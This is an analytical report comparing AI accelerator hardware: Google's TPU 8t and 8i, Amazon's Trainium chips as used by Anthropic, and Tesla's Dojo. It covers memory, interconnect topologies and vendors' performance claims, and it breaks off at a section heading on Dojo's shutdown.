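In April 2026 Google announced its eighth TPU generation as two chips. TPU 8t is for pre-training. TPU 8i is for serving finished models and for sampling, which means generating the attempts that are scored in reinforcement learning. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, attributes the split to a forecast Google made several years earlier that demand for inference would grow as companies put large models into daily use. He writes that the rise of AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, then convinced Google that training and serving each needed its own chip.

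At Hot Chips, a yearly conference on chip design, Google argued that a chip built for both training and inference carries circuits that sit idle during one of them. According to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), its speakers said that this "dark silicon" takes up area and part of the power budget. They also said that Google had roughly alternated between inference and training designs in the past, so the new step was to produce both in one year. Google may have managed this partly by using two design partners. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that Broadcom co-designed 8t and MediaTek led the work on 8i.

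### The two chips part by part

The figures for the new chips come mainly from Google's engineers, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest published peak per chip (petaFLOPS, 10^15 FLOPS) | 4.6 in FP8 | 12.6 in FP4 | 10.1 in FP4 |
| HBM capacity | 192 GiB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 7,300 | 6,528 | 8,601 |
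| Main on-chip SRAM (MB) | 128 | 128 | 384 |
| Dedicated links, total each way (GB/s) | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Helper processor | SparseCore | SparseCore | Collectives Acceleration Engine |
| Network within a pod | 3D torus | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Chips per pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 |

TPU 8i is physically larger than TPU 8t. It has two compute dies (pieces of silicon), while 8t has one, and it has eight stacks of HBM. ServeTheHome counts six stacks on 8t and heise online counts four, but six fits the published capacities, because both chips would then have 36 GB per stack.

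The extra memory on 8i is for decode, the phase of inference most limited by memory. TPU 8i has 32% more HBM bandwidth than 8t and 20% less FP4 compute. Its SRAM is three times as large so that more of the key-value cache, the stored record of earlier tokens, can stay on the chip. At Patel and Singh's figure for Llama 3 70B, about a third of a megabyte per token of context, one chip's SRAM would hold fewer than 1,200 tokens, and all the SRAM in 1,024 chips would hold about nine conversations of 128,000 tokens. Models with more compact caches would do better, but most of a long conversation's cache will still be in HBM, so Google's claim that 8i can hold "massive" caches on the chip needs some qualification.

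TPU 8t keeps the SparseCore, which looks up embeddings and handles some of the collective operations. TPU 8i replaces Ironwood's four SparseCores with one Collectives Acceleration Engine, which does little except combine results from different cores and chips. The engine is beside the network hardware on a separate input-output die, so data from other chips don't cross to a compute die or pass through HBM before being added up. Gupta and Mugazambi say this cuts the on-chip delay of a collective operation by up to five times. This delay matters during decode because the chip performs such operations in every layer for every token and has little arithmetic to do in the meantime.

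To reduce waiting during training, Google enlarged 8t's vector unit relative to its matrix unit, so that normalisation and conversions between number formats can run while the matrix unit is multiplying.

### Torus against Boardfly

A message in a torus travels from neighbour to neighbour, and the farthest chip is halfway round each ring. For 1,024 chips arranged 8 × 8 × 16, Gupta and Mugazambi count the longest journey as:

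8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

Boardfly has three levels. Four chips share a board, copper cables connect eight boards into a group of 32 chips, and optical fibres connect up to 36 groups. Every board has a direct link to every other board in its group, and every group has a direct link to every other group. That makes 1,152 chips, of which a job can use 1,024. The longest journey is seven hops:

1. The message moves to the chip on its own board that has the right copper link.
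2. It crosses to another board in the same group.
3. It moves to the chip on that board that has the right optical link.
4. It crosses to the destination group.
5. It moves to the chip with a link to the destination board.
6. It crosses to that board.
7. It moves to the destination chip.

(This count requires each chip to reach the other three on its board directly. Gupta and Mugazambi describe the board once as fully connected and once as a ring, which would make some of these steps longer.)

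Training dense models, which have no experts, rarely sends data over many hops. To sum gradients, each chip passes a portion to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on round the ring. Every transfer is one hop, and all the links are busy at once. The transfers are also predictable, so the software can fetch the next layer's weights while the current layer is still computing, and a few more microseconds of delay make no difference.

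In all-to-all traffic, every chip sends different data to every other chip. Mixture-of-experts models produce this traffic because the router selects each token's experts as the model runs, and those experts may be on any chip. On the 8 × 8 × 16 torus, an average message uses capacity on eight links, so the network delivers about an eighth of the useful data it would deliver between neighbours. Boardfly lowers the average to between five and six links by a rough count, a proportionally smaller reduction than the drop in the longest path from 16 links to 7. But the longest path matters too, because a layer can't finish until its slowest message arrives. It matters most in decode, where messages are small and latency makes up most of their transfer time. Google says Boardfly improves latency by up to 50% for workloads with heavy communication.

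Pre-training a mixture-of-experts model also creates all-to-all traffic, but developers can limit how far this traffic travels by keeping a set of experts within a small part of the torus. In a block of 4 × 4 × 4 chips whose rings close, no two chips are more than six hops apart. Boardfly would also suit 8t poorly because it doesn't scale well. Each board has 16 outward links and uses 11 of them inside its group, which leaves 40 optical links per group. If every group links directly to every other, the network can have at most 41 groups, or 1,312 chips. A pod of 9,600 chips would have 300 groups, each needing 299 links, whereas a chip in a 3D torus needs six links however large the network is.

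### Testing the gain over Ironwood

Google says 8t has "nearly 3x" the compute performance of Ironwood per pod and up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar. The first figure matches the pods' peak performance, which is 121 exaFLOPS for 8t and 42.5 for Ironwood, a ratio of 2.85. An 8t pod has 4% more chips, and each chip's peak is 2.73 times as high.

However, 8t's peak is in FP4 and Ironwood's is in FP8. Gupta and Mugazambi say that FP4 doubles the throughput of 8t's matrix unit, which implies an FP8 peak of about 6.3 petaFLOPS. In FP8, the gain over Ironwood is therefore about 1.37 times per chip and 1.42 times per pod. The rest of the gain depends on whether a developer can train in FP4 without harming the model.

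The price-performance figure is harder to check, because Google doesn't state the model, number format or prices behind it. It would be 2.7 if Google had compared the two chips' peak performance and assumed the same price per chip. That is a guess, but the match is close enough that buyers should ask Google how it calculated the figure.

According to heise online, an 8i pod delivers 11.6 exaFLOPS in FP8, or 10.1 petaFLOPS per chip, which is exactly Google's figure for FP4. Either one of these figures is mislabelled or 8i runs no faster in FP4 than in FP8. If the latter, the inference chip would be about 60% faster than the training chip for FP8 work.

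TPU 8t does arithmetic faster than Ironwood, but its HBM bandwidth is about 11% lower. By the roofline rule, it must therefore do more operations per byte read to reach its peak speed.

| | Ironwood, FP8 | TPU 8t, FP8 (implied) | TPU 8t, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (petaFLOPS) | 4.6 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| FLOP needed per byte | about 630 | about 970 | about 1,930 |
| Tokens needed per load of the weights | about 316 | about 480 | about 480 |

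The threefold rise from about 630 to 1,930 increases the number of tokens needed by only about half, because an FP4 weight takes up half a byte and each byte the chip reads therefore brings in two weights instead of one. Pre-training gives each chip thousands of tokens, so the large matrix multiplications should still keep 8t busy.

Unlike matrix multiplications, normalisation and the optimiser's updates do only a few operations per byte, so they gain nothing from faster multipliers. When HBM limits their speed, they run slower on 8t than on Ironwood. According to ServeTheHome, Google told the conference that not all functions map to FP4. The software therefore has to combine small operations so that intermediate results stay in SRAM, which is no larger than before, and run as many of them as possible alongside the matrix multiplications.

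The shares of time that Nvidia measured on its own GPUs allow a rough estimate of the speedup for a whole run. If matrix multiplication takes 70% of a run's time on Ironwood and becomes 2.73 times faster while the rest stays the same, the whole run becomes 1.8 times faster. With a share of 50%, it becomes less than 1.5 times faster. Better overlap would raise both speedups.

The earlier 10^26 FLOP run takes about 68 days on an Ironwood pod in FP8 at 40% utilisation. On a pod of 8t, it would take about 48 days in FP8 or 24 days in FP4 at the same utilisation, though that utilisation is optimistic for FP4 because of the slower operations. Vahdat's claim that 8t cuts the development cycle of a frontier model "from months to weeks" depends heavily on FP4 or on using more pods.

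Google's claim of up to twice the performance per watt may also compare FP4 with FP8, in which case efficiency in a single format has barely changed. But ServeTheHome's account suggests that Google based the figure on training that mixes several formats, which would make some of the gain real.

The clearest improvement in 8t is in the links between chips. Their bandwidth doubled, growing faster than arithmetic throughput for the first time since TPU v5p. If 8t's BF16 peak grew in the same proportion as its FP8 peak, data parallelism needs about 2,900 tokens per chip, down from nearly 4,300 on Ironwood.

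### From one pod to a million chips

An 8t pod has 300 racks of 32 chips each and about two petabytes of HBM in total. Optical circuit switches still arrange it into slices and replace failed chips with spares. Google says the system can also route traffic around a faulty link without stopping the job, and it has added a test that checks parts of each chip in idle moments. If Google meets its target of over 97% goodput, that would be a large improvement on the 93% that Gemini 2.5 reached on TPU v5p.

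Earlier TPUs received training data through the host computer's processor and memory, but TPU 8t can read it from storage directly into its HBM. Gupta and Mugazambi say storage access is ten times as fast as on Ironwood. The hosts now use Axion, Google's own CPU.

Earlier generations connected pods through Google's general data-centre network, but TPU 8t has a dedicated network called Virgo. Its switches have many ports and are arranged in only two layers, so a message passes through fewer of them. Virgo is also non-blocking, meaning it has enough capacity for all the chips to send at full speed at once. It connects about 134,000 chips (14 pods), with a combined peak of roughly 1,700 exaFLOPS in FP4.

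Google says that Virgo offers up to four times the previous bandwidth. Four times Ironwood's 12.5 GB per second is 50 GB per second per chip, about 1/24 of what 8t's dedicated links carry in each direction, compared with 1/48 on Ironwood. Developers will therefore still want to divide the model within a pod and send mainly gradients between pods.

Google's claimed training cluster of a million chips would extend beyond a single Virgo network. In *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) explain that it would span several data-centre sites, with Google's Pathways software coordinating the work. They promise near-linear scaling, so that doubling the chips would nearly halve the training time, but they don't describe a training run on a million chips.

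A million chips is about 104 pods. If the pods train with data parallelism, even one million tokens per pod makes a batch of about 104 million tokens, and past some size, increasing the batch further does little to improve training. Reinforcement learning could use this many chips more easily, because separate groups of chips can generate attempts without waiting for one another.

### How far 8t is a training chip

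TPU 8t is a training chip in the sense that Google made its design trade-offs in favour of pre-training. Gupta and Mugazambi say that both 8t and 8i support the full life cycle of a model, and Vahdat states that "both chips can run various workloads". Google even recommends 8i for post-training, which is a form of training because it changes the model's weights. A chip built for decode is a reasonable choice there, since generating attempts took half or more of each step's time in the measurements that Gholipour and colleagues collected. Google had also favoured one side before, when it designed TPU v1 and TPU v4 lite for inference.

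The "training chip" label is loose, because one of two further systems Google announced in November 2026, TPU 8tx, uses the same silicon as 8t but is mainly for inference. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) describes a secure enclave in the hardware that keeps data and model weights isolated while the chip works on them. Google is aiming 8tx at governments and regulated companies, and also recommends it for small-scale training. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that 8tx has AMD host processors and a Boardfly network, so the 8t chip can work without the torus or the Axion host.

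The other system, TPU 8i Max, puts two 8i chips in one package for models that handle very long contexts. It doubles the 8i's compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth, keeping the balance between them the same. Tom's Hardware notes that this modular approach lets Google release new systems in months rather than the years a new chip takes.

None of the four was on general sale in mid-November. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* listed them all as "coming soon", although Google had promised 8t and 8i for later in 2026, and Ironwood was the newest TPU generally available to rent. On 16 November, Google (2026) published results for MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, using Ironwood and Nvidia GPUs. Independent tests may take longer still, since SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) published the first independent inference results for Ironwood only that September.

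There is no public sign yet of a model trained on 8t, but one may exist, because Google can use a TPU internally before renting it to customers and its model cards can be vague about hardware. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* says that the model was trained on TPUs but not which generation. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that TPU systems contributed meaningfully to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter, but it doesn't specify a generation either. As of early December 2026, the case for 8t rests on Google's specifications and its own comparisons with Ironwood.

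## Amazon's Trainium and its use by Anthropic

Google now makes separate chips for training and inference, while Amazon has kept one main chip, Trainium, for both. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), released the Inferentia chip for inference in 2019, and Trainium was originally its chip for training. In October 2025 Amazon still described Trainium2 as "built specifically for training". About five weeks later, AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) promoted Trainium3 for its "token economics" in agents, reasoning models and video generation. Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* noted the change of message, and AWS now lists the whole family under "Training and Inference Chips".

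According to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), AWS said at its technical keynote in December 2026 that reinforcement learning runs training and inference side by side, so a customer with one type of chip can move capacity between the two as its needs change.

### Inside a NeuronCore

Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design group, builds each Trainium from cores called NeuronCores. Trainium3 has eight of them, four on each of its two compute dies. Each core has four engines:

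- The tensor engine multiplies matrices in small tiles, such as 128 × 128.
- The vector engine combines streams of numbers, for example by adding them up.
- The scalar engine applies a function to each number separately. One example is the exponential in softmax, the step in which attention turns its scores into weights.
- The GPSIMD engine does whatever doesn't fit the others. It contains eight programmable processors that run ordinary C or C++ code, according to 3DTested.

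The engines share two banks of fast SRAM. PSUM collects the tensor engine's results, and SBUF holds most other data. As on a TPU, the program controls what goes into the SRAM, and separate DMA engines copy data to and from HBM.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes its own low-level programs for these engines. Jonathan Gray, who leads its inference work on Trainium, went through one of them in a talk in December 2025, for which Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published an automatic transcript. The program was an attention kernel (a kernel is a small program for one part of a model's work). Gray's rule was that the tensor engine should always be multiplying, and his team made three changes:

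1. They switched the kernel's first large matrix multiplication from BF16 to FP8, which doubled its speed.
2. The profiler showed gaps in the tensor engine's work during attention, because the vector engine was moving results between the SRAM banks in many small operations. Using fewer, larger moves made attention 13% faster.
3. Chips normally exchange results by way of HBM at both ends. The team sent the data directly from one chip's SRAM to another's, which cut the delay in decode.

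The finished kernel used about 60% of the tensor engine's capacity on Trainium2 and over 90% on Trainium3. Both figures are for a single inference kernel, and a whole training run would probably use a much smaller share.

Trainium3's designers had expected softmax to be a bottleneck. It needs more precision than FP8 offers, so faster FP8 multiplication alone would have left the tensor engine idle while softmax ran. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, said in the same talk that Trainium3 runs softmax four times as fast as before. Google enlarged TPU 8t's vector unit to deal with the same problem. Trainium3 also has circuits for microscaling, which gives each small group of numbers its own scale factor so that one very large value doesn't cause the rest to be rounded to zero.

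### From chips to UltraServers

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak (petaFLOPS) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6.0 |
| FP8 peak (petaFLOPS) | 1.3 | 2.52 | 12.6 |
| FP4 peak (petaFLOPS) | none | 2.52 | 25.2 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 96 | 144 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 2,900 | 4,900 | 24,500 |
| Tokens needed per load of the weights, FP8 | about 220 | about 260 | about 260 |
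| Largest scale-up domain (chips) | 64 | 144 | 1,152 |

The Trainium4 column shows Trainium3's figures scaled by AWS's published multiples. Trainium3's BF16 and FP4 figures are based on *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In it, Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) report that Trainium3 doubled the FP8 rate, left BF16 unchanged and runs FP4 no faster than FP8.

AWS calls its scale-up domain an UltraServer. For Trainium2, it consists of four 16-chip servers connected by NeuronLink in a 4 × 4 × 4 torus. Trainium3 doubles the link bandwidth to about 1,200 GB per second in each direction, twice what Ironwood has. AWS also added switches to Trainium3 so that data can pass between any two trays of chips in one hop, mainly to handle the all-to-all traffic of mixture-of-experts models.

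The largest Trainium3 UltraServer has 144 chips, a peak of 362 petaFLOPS in FP8 and about 20.7 terabytes of HBM, enough for the 16 terabytes a trillion-parameter model needs before activations. Amazon says this system has 4.4 times the compute of a Trainium2 UltraServer. The gain comes from having 2.25 times as many chips, each 1.94 times as fast in FP8. A developer training in BF16 would get only the 2.25-fold gain from the additional chips. The 144-chip version needs liquid cooling, and Patel and colleagues expected most Trainium3 chips delivered in 2026 to go into an air-cooled version with 64 chips.

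### Why the chips are modest

Trainium3 and Ironwood both came out in 2025. A Trainium3 chip has about 55% of an Ironwood chip's peak throughput in FP8 and 29% in BF16. It would take 117 of the largest Trainium3 UltraServers to match one Ironwood pod in FP8.

Patel and colleagues attribute this to Amazon's aims of maximising performance per dollar of total cost of ownership (the cost of buying, powering and running the hardware) and deploying quickly. The chips sit on an organic base layer, which is much cheaper than the usual silicon one. The links use PCIe, a standard connection for computer parts, and AWS planned to use three different switches over Trainium3's lifetime instead of waiting for the best one. Annapurna does the first stages of the design itself and leaves its design partners less profit than Broadcom earns on comparable projects. SemiAnalysis adds that the buildings follow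 the air-cooled plan AWS was using five years earlier.

AWS also says that it cut the time between receiving chips and renting them out by 70% over Trainium2's life. Diamant described Trainium3 trays that robots can assemble and technicians can repair part by part. These savings matter more when a company needs a million chips than when it needs ten thousand.

The disadvantage appears when one training run has to cover many small domains. Each Trainium2 chip has about 25 GB per second of bandwidth to other UltraServers. By the roofline rule, an UltraServer that holds its own copy of a dense model must process about 27,000 tokens per step, or gradient exchange will take longer than the BF16 arithmetic. That is easy for 64 chips, but half a million chips make about 7,800 UltraServers, which would need a total batch of more than 200 million tokens. A trillion-parameter model needs at least three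 UltraServers per copy, which reduces the batch to about 70 million tokens. Developers can reduce it further by spreading each copy over more UltraServers, but this increases idle time in the pipeline.

### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is the cluster of Trainium2 chips that AWS built for Anthropic. *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, December 2024) described it as a 400,000-chip project under construction. On 29 October 2025, AWS announced that the cluster was in use, with nearly half a million chips. AWS said it provided more than five times the compute Anthropic had used to train its earlier models. This figure compares capacity and doesn't describe any particular training run.

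Published chip counts range from half a million to a million because the lower number covers only Rainier, as AWS announced it, while the higher one covers all the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic uses. On the day of the announcement, Amazon expected Claude to be on more than a million chips by the end of the year, while Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that it already was. Diamant told Albergotti that the potential peak was 1,300 exaFLOPS, which a million Trainium2 chips would reach in FP8. By April 2026, Anthropic was using over one million chips (Anthropic, 2026).

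The largest site is at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Converge Digest counted seven working data centres and reported plans for 30 buildings. Albergotti's source said other parts of Rainier were in Pennsylvania and Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimated in October 2026 that the chips at New Carlisle alone were equivalent to 818,000 H100s, and that they and the other computing equipment there could draw 1,037 megawatts. If Epoch AI compared the chips by peak performance, this would be roughly 1.2 million Trainium2s, since each has about two thirds of an H100's peak performance. The estimate relies on satellite images, regulatory filings and press reports. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $39.3 billion.

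### What Anthropic runs on the chips

The evidence is strongest for inference. Gray said in December 2025 that Trainium2 served most of Anthropic's traffic, across Anthropic's own products and AWS's service for renting models. There is little evidence about individual models. Ben's Bites' *AWS says Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 launched on its Trainium2 GPUs* preserves a CNBC headline from 2025, but "launched on" most naturally means that the chips served the model at release. The headline doesn't establish where Anthropic trained the model.

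Anthropic trains on Trainium in some form. Its statement of April 2026 says that it uses the chips "to train and serve Claude", and its head of compute, James Bradbury, says much the same in a testimonial for AWS. Neither statement names a model. Albergotti reports that most of Rainier's chips did inference and that Anthropic used a portion of them for training runs in the evening, pausing the runs when daytime traffic rose. Chen and Patel (2026) write in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Anthropic runs production inference and reinforcement learning rollouts on Trainium2 and Trainium3. Rollouts are the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, so producing them is inference done for training.

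None of these accounts shows that Anthropic pre-trained a particular Claude model on Trainium. It may well have done so without announcing it, since companies have little reason to publish such details, but Rainier's size alone isn't evidence of it. The evening schedule shows one practical advantage of using the same chip for training and inference. A cluster large enough for the busiest hour has spare chips at night, which Anthropic can use for training.

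### What one large customer changes

Anthropic's effect on the hardware is clearest in the choice of system. AWS offered Trainium2 in groups of 16 or 64 chips. Patel and colleagues expected most of the chips to go into the 64-chip version, because Rainier accounted for most of the demand and Anthropic's models needed the larger group for inference. Anthropic's influence on the chip itself is harder to trace. DataCenterNews US reports that Anthropic's engineers worked with Annapurna to optimise the hardware, but doesn't identify a circuit that changed as a result.

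The effect is easier to see in software. Anthropic told DataCenterNews US that it was writing kernels that work directly with the silicon and contributing to Neuron, AWS's software for Trainium. AWS provided the fine control and detailed measurements that a team doing this work wants. Its kernel language lets programmers work with individual instructions, and its profiler records each engine's activity to the nanosecond.

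A Neuron setting determines how many physical cores a program treats as a single core. Patel and colleagues say that specialist engineers at Amazon and Anthropic want it set to one or two, while most researchers would prefer eight, so that they can program the whole chip as one device. Trainium3 launched with support for only one and two, so those researchers had to wait longer for the setting they preferred, which AWS planned to add in mid-2026.

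Training research suffered most from this. Chen and Patel say that a model in service changes slowly, so a hand-written kernel is used for long enough to be worth the effort. Researchers try many variations of a model and need software that can run all of them without special work. Trainium was therefore good at inference before it was convenient for training research. AWS has since made it work directly with PyTorch, the framework most researchers use, and in principle a program written for Nvidia's GPUs can run on Trainium after changing one word. Chen and Patel liked the new version when they tried it in October 2026, but they found several bugs and judged it far less mature than CUDA, Nvidia's software platform.

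A customer of this size also reduces the risk of designing a new chip. In April 2026, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS technology, including Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Trainium4 was then more than a year from production, and its performance targets were still changing. AWS could plan its orders around an assured buyer, while Anthropic accepted the risk that the chip would be late or not suit its models in 2027. Amazon is also seeking other buyers. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that the company will start selling Trainium3 for use outside AWS in 2027.

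### Trainium3SR

On 1 December 2026 AWS announced Trainium3SR, a system that pairs Trainium3 with a new chip that stores its data in SRAM. Trainium3 does prefill and the SRAM chip then does decode (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Amazon's new model Ergo produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and peaks at 2,200 with both chips.

A rough calculation shows why this takes SRAM. Xie and colleagues give Ergo 55 billion active parameters out of 1.1 trillion. Stored in 8 bits, the active ones take up 55 GB. Reading them 2,200 times a second for one user takes 121 terabytes per second, or the full HBM bandwidth of about 25 Trainium3 chips. (Techniques that produce several tokens per reading would lower the figure.)

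Google had also built a dedicated chip for decode, the TPU 8i. Unlike Google, Amazon keeps prefill on the chip it uses for training. Trainium3SR was in limited preview in early December.

### Trainium4's targets

In December 2025 Amazon promised that Trainium4 would have at least six times Trainium3's performance in FP4, three times in FP8 and four times the memory bandwidth. A year later AWS raised these figures to ten times in FP4, five times in FP8 and five times the bandwidth. The first Trainium4 systems should enter production in the second half of 2027 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). AWS credits part of the increase in performance to AI agents that helped optimise the chip's circuits.

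The tenfold figure for Trainium4 compares both chips in FP4, so it is a fairer comparison than Google's for TPU 8t. It still favours the new chip, because Trainium4 runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8, while Trainium3 runs both at the same speed. In FP8, the gain is fivefold. AWS also gives a ninefold gain in BF16, where Trainium3 had not improved on Trainium2.

Trainium4's memory bandwidth is due to rise as fast as its FP8 compute, so the chip would still need to process only about 260 tokens each time it loads the weights. The same figure rose from about 316 on Ironwood to about 480 on TPU 8t. Keeping bandwidth in step with compute requires expensive memory and helps decode much more than pre-training, which is consistent with Amazon wanting a single chip to do both.

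AWS says that Trainium4 will be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3, a much smaller gain than in peak compute, but doesn't name a number format. If the figure is for FP8, each chip would draw about 2.5 times as much power at its peak as Trainium3, and if it is for FP4, five times as much. In a data centre with a fixed power supply, Trainium4 would only double the compute. Its FP8 target equals TPU 8t's peak in FP4, so it would no longer be a modest chip.

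Up to 1,152 Trainium4 chips will form one domain, with twice the link bandwidth per chip. A full domain would have an FP8 peak of about 14.5 exaFLOPS, 40 times that of the largest Trainium3 UltraServer but a third of an Ironwood pod's.

Trainium4 will also decode a new compressed format in hardware. Diamant (2026), in *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI*, says the format reaches 98% of the theoretical limit on precision. The tests that 凤凰网 describes used the weights of finished models, so the result applies to inference and doesn't show that developers can train in four bits.

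### Amazon's cost claims

Amazon says Anthropic and other customers have cut their training costs by up to 50% "compared to alternatives". It doesn't name the alternatives, the models or the number formats, and "up to" means the typical saving could be much lower. Amazon claimed that Trainium2 had 30 to 40% better price-performance than comparable GPU systems. Anthropic isn't neutral either, because Amazon is one of its investors.

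Amazon's efficiency figures for Trainium3 are also hard to reconcile. The same announcement gives a fourfold improvement for the UltraServer and 40% for the chip, and Diamant's talk gave five times as many tokens per megawatt on one OpenAI model. The fourfold and fivefold figures probably include gains from faster memory, larger domains and better software.

The best outside evidence is about inference. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, replayed real coding-agent sessions on several accelerators and compared performance relative to total cost of ownership. Trainium3 beat Nvidia's GB300 on this measure at every response speed they tested. Amazon's engineers helped check the experiments, and the comparison uses the owner's costs, not the prices AWS charges. Even so, the study supports the claim that a chip with modest peak performance can be cheaper to run. It doesn't test the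 claim about training, where the cost also depends on scaling across many UltraServers and on engineers' time.

Only Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin accelerator outperformed Trainium3 in the test, and AWS began renting it out four days after the results appeared. AWS also plans to install two million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years.

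## Tesla's Dojo and the Cerebras wafer

Amazon uses the SRAM chip in Trainium3SR only for decode, but Tesla and Cerebras earlier built whole training machines around SRAM. To avoid fetching data from HBM or other chips, they packed small cores tightly together and gave each its own SRAM. Most data then travel only a few millimetres, but the machine can hold far less data.

### The D1 chip and its tile

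Tesla designed Dojo to train the networks that drive its cars, using video the cars record. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, first mentioned the project in 2019, and the company presented the hardware in August 2021. Its D1 chip, which TSMC makes on a 7-nanometre process, is a grid of 354 small processors called nodes. *The Microarchitecture of DOJO, Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer* (Tesla engineers Talpes, Sarma and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chip has a peak of 362 trillion FLOPS and 440 MB of SRAM. According to SemiAnalysis' *Tesla Dojo*, the peak is the same in BF16 and in CFP8, Tesla's own 8-bit format. Using 8-bit numbers therefore saved memory on the D1 but did not speed up its arithmetic.

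Each node has 1.25 MB of SRAM, runs its own program and exchanges data with its neighbours. At the 2 GHz that Tesla reported, a node performs about 512 operations per cycle in BF16, compared with 32,768 for a TPU v2 core. The D1 has no HBM and no direct connection to external memory. Each of its four edges has 4 TB per second of bandwidth, and together they have over ten times the total bandwidth of an Ironwood chip's links. Perspectives' *Tesla Project Dojo Overview* described the design as unusually "network rich" and "memory light".

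Tesla mounts 25 D1 chips in a 5 × 5 square to make a tile. Power and cooling reach the chips vertically, which leaves all four edges free for connections to other tiles. ServeTheHome's *Tesla Dojo AI Tile Microarchitecture* lists 11 GB of SRAM per tile and a 15-kilowatt power supply, or roughly 600 watts per chip. The tile's peak performance is about 9 petaFLOPS in BF16.

Six tiles make a tray, two trays fill a cabinet and ten cabinets form an ExaPOD, as AIwire (2021) reported from the launch. An ExaPOD therefore has 3,000 chips, just over a million nodes and a peak of 1.1 exaFLOPS in BF16. Google's TPU v4 pod, also built on a 7-nanometre process, has the same peak but about 140 TB of HBM, compared with the ExaPOD's 1.3 TB of SRAM.

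### How a training job got its data

Tesla put the missing HBM on a second custom chip, the Dojo interface processor. Cards with these chips plug into the edges of a tray, and ServeTheHome counts 160 GB of this shared memory per tile. That would give an ExaPOD at most 19 TB. A training job on video ran roughly as follows:

1. Host computers read recorded clips from storage, decoded them and prepared them as training examples.
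2. The hosts sent the examples to the interface processors' memory over PCIe links of 32 GB per second.
3. The interface processors passed the data into the grid from its edge, and the nodes relayed them to wherever the program needed them.
4. Each node worked on the data in its own SRAM and exchanged results with other nodes.
5. The nodes summed their gradients along a tree that the compiler had planned in advance. Packets could arrive in any order, so the receiver counted them to know when it had them all.

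A message between distant nodes would have to cross many chips, so it could leave the grid and travel between interface processors over Ethernet.

xpu.pub's *Tesla Dojo Loses Mojo* reports that an early version of Dojo reached only 4% utilisation because its chips were starved of data. It blames the absence of interface processors, which Tesla supposedly added later. That explanation is doubtful. A transcript of the 2021 launch published by TweakTown already has interface processors at each end of the grid, connecting it to the hosts.

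Tesla gave a different explanation at its AI Day in September 2022. Its engineers said the host computer could not load video fast enough, so the accelerators were busy only about 4% of the time. They spread the loading over more hosts, connected through Tesla's own Ethernet protocol, and reported that the figure rose to 97%. Both numbers must be shares of time, since no real training run reaches 97% of peak FLOPS. The 4% figure is real, but it is poor evidence against the D1 itself because it describes a problem in steps 1 and 2 that Tesla said it had fixed.

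This problem is much worse for video than for text. A batch of 4 million text tokens takes up about 16 MB, the same as four or five uncompressed colour frames from the 1.2-megapixel cameras in Tesla's older cars.

### A machine for image networks

In 2023 Tesla mainly trained convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter has few weights, which the network reuses at thousands of positions. The finished network also had to fit on a cheap chip in the car, which limited its size. Patel and Kostovic (2023), in *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, judged that Dojo suited this work well, especially since GPU utilisation on it was very poor. They thought Dojo was not useful for large language models because they need too much memory bandwidth.

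Memory capacity is the more basic problem. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, one D1 can hold the training state of 27.5 million parameters and a tile can hold that of 690 million, with no room left for activations. The training state of a trillion-parameter model would fill the SRAM of 12 ExaPODs.

Once the weights no longer fit in SRAM, they have to come from the interface processors, and bandwidth becomes a problem. ServeTheHome reports 4.5 TB per second for each edge of a tile. By the roofline rule, a tile that reads its weights through one edge needs about 2,000 tokens per load in BF16 to stay busy, compared with 316 for Ironwood. Tiles that share the same interface processors need more. Pre-training could supply that many tokens, so Dojo could probably have trained a language model of moderate size. But it would have worked mostly from its slower memory, even though the fast SRAM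 was the reason for building it.

### Dojo's shutdown and restart

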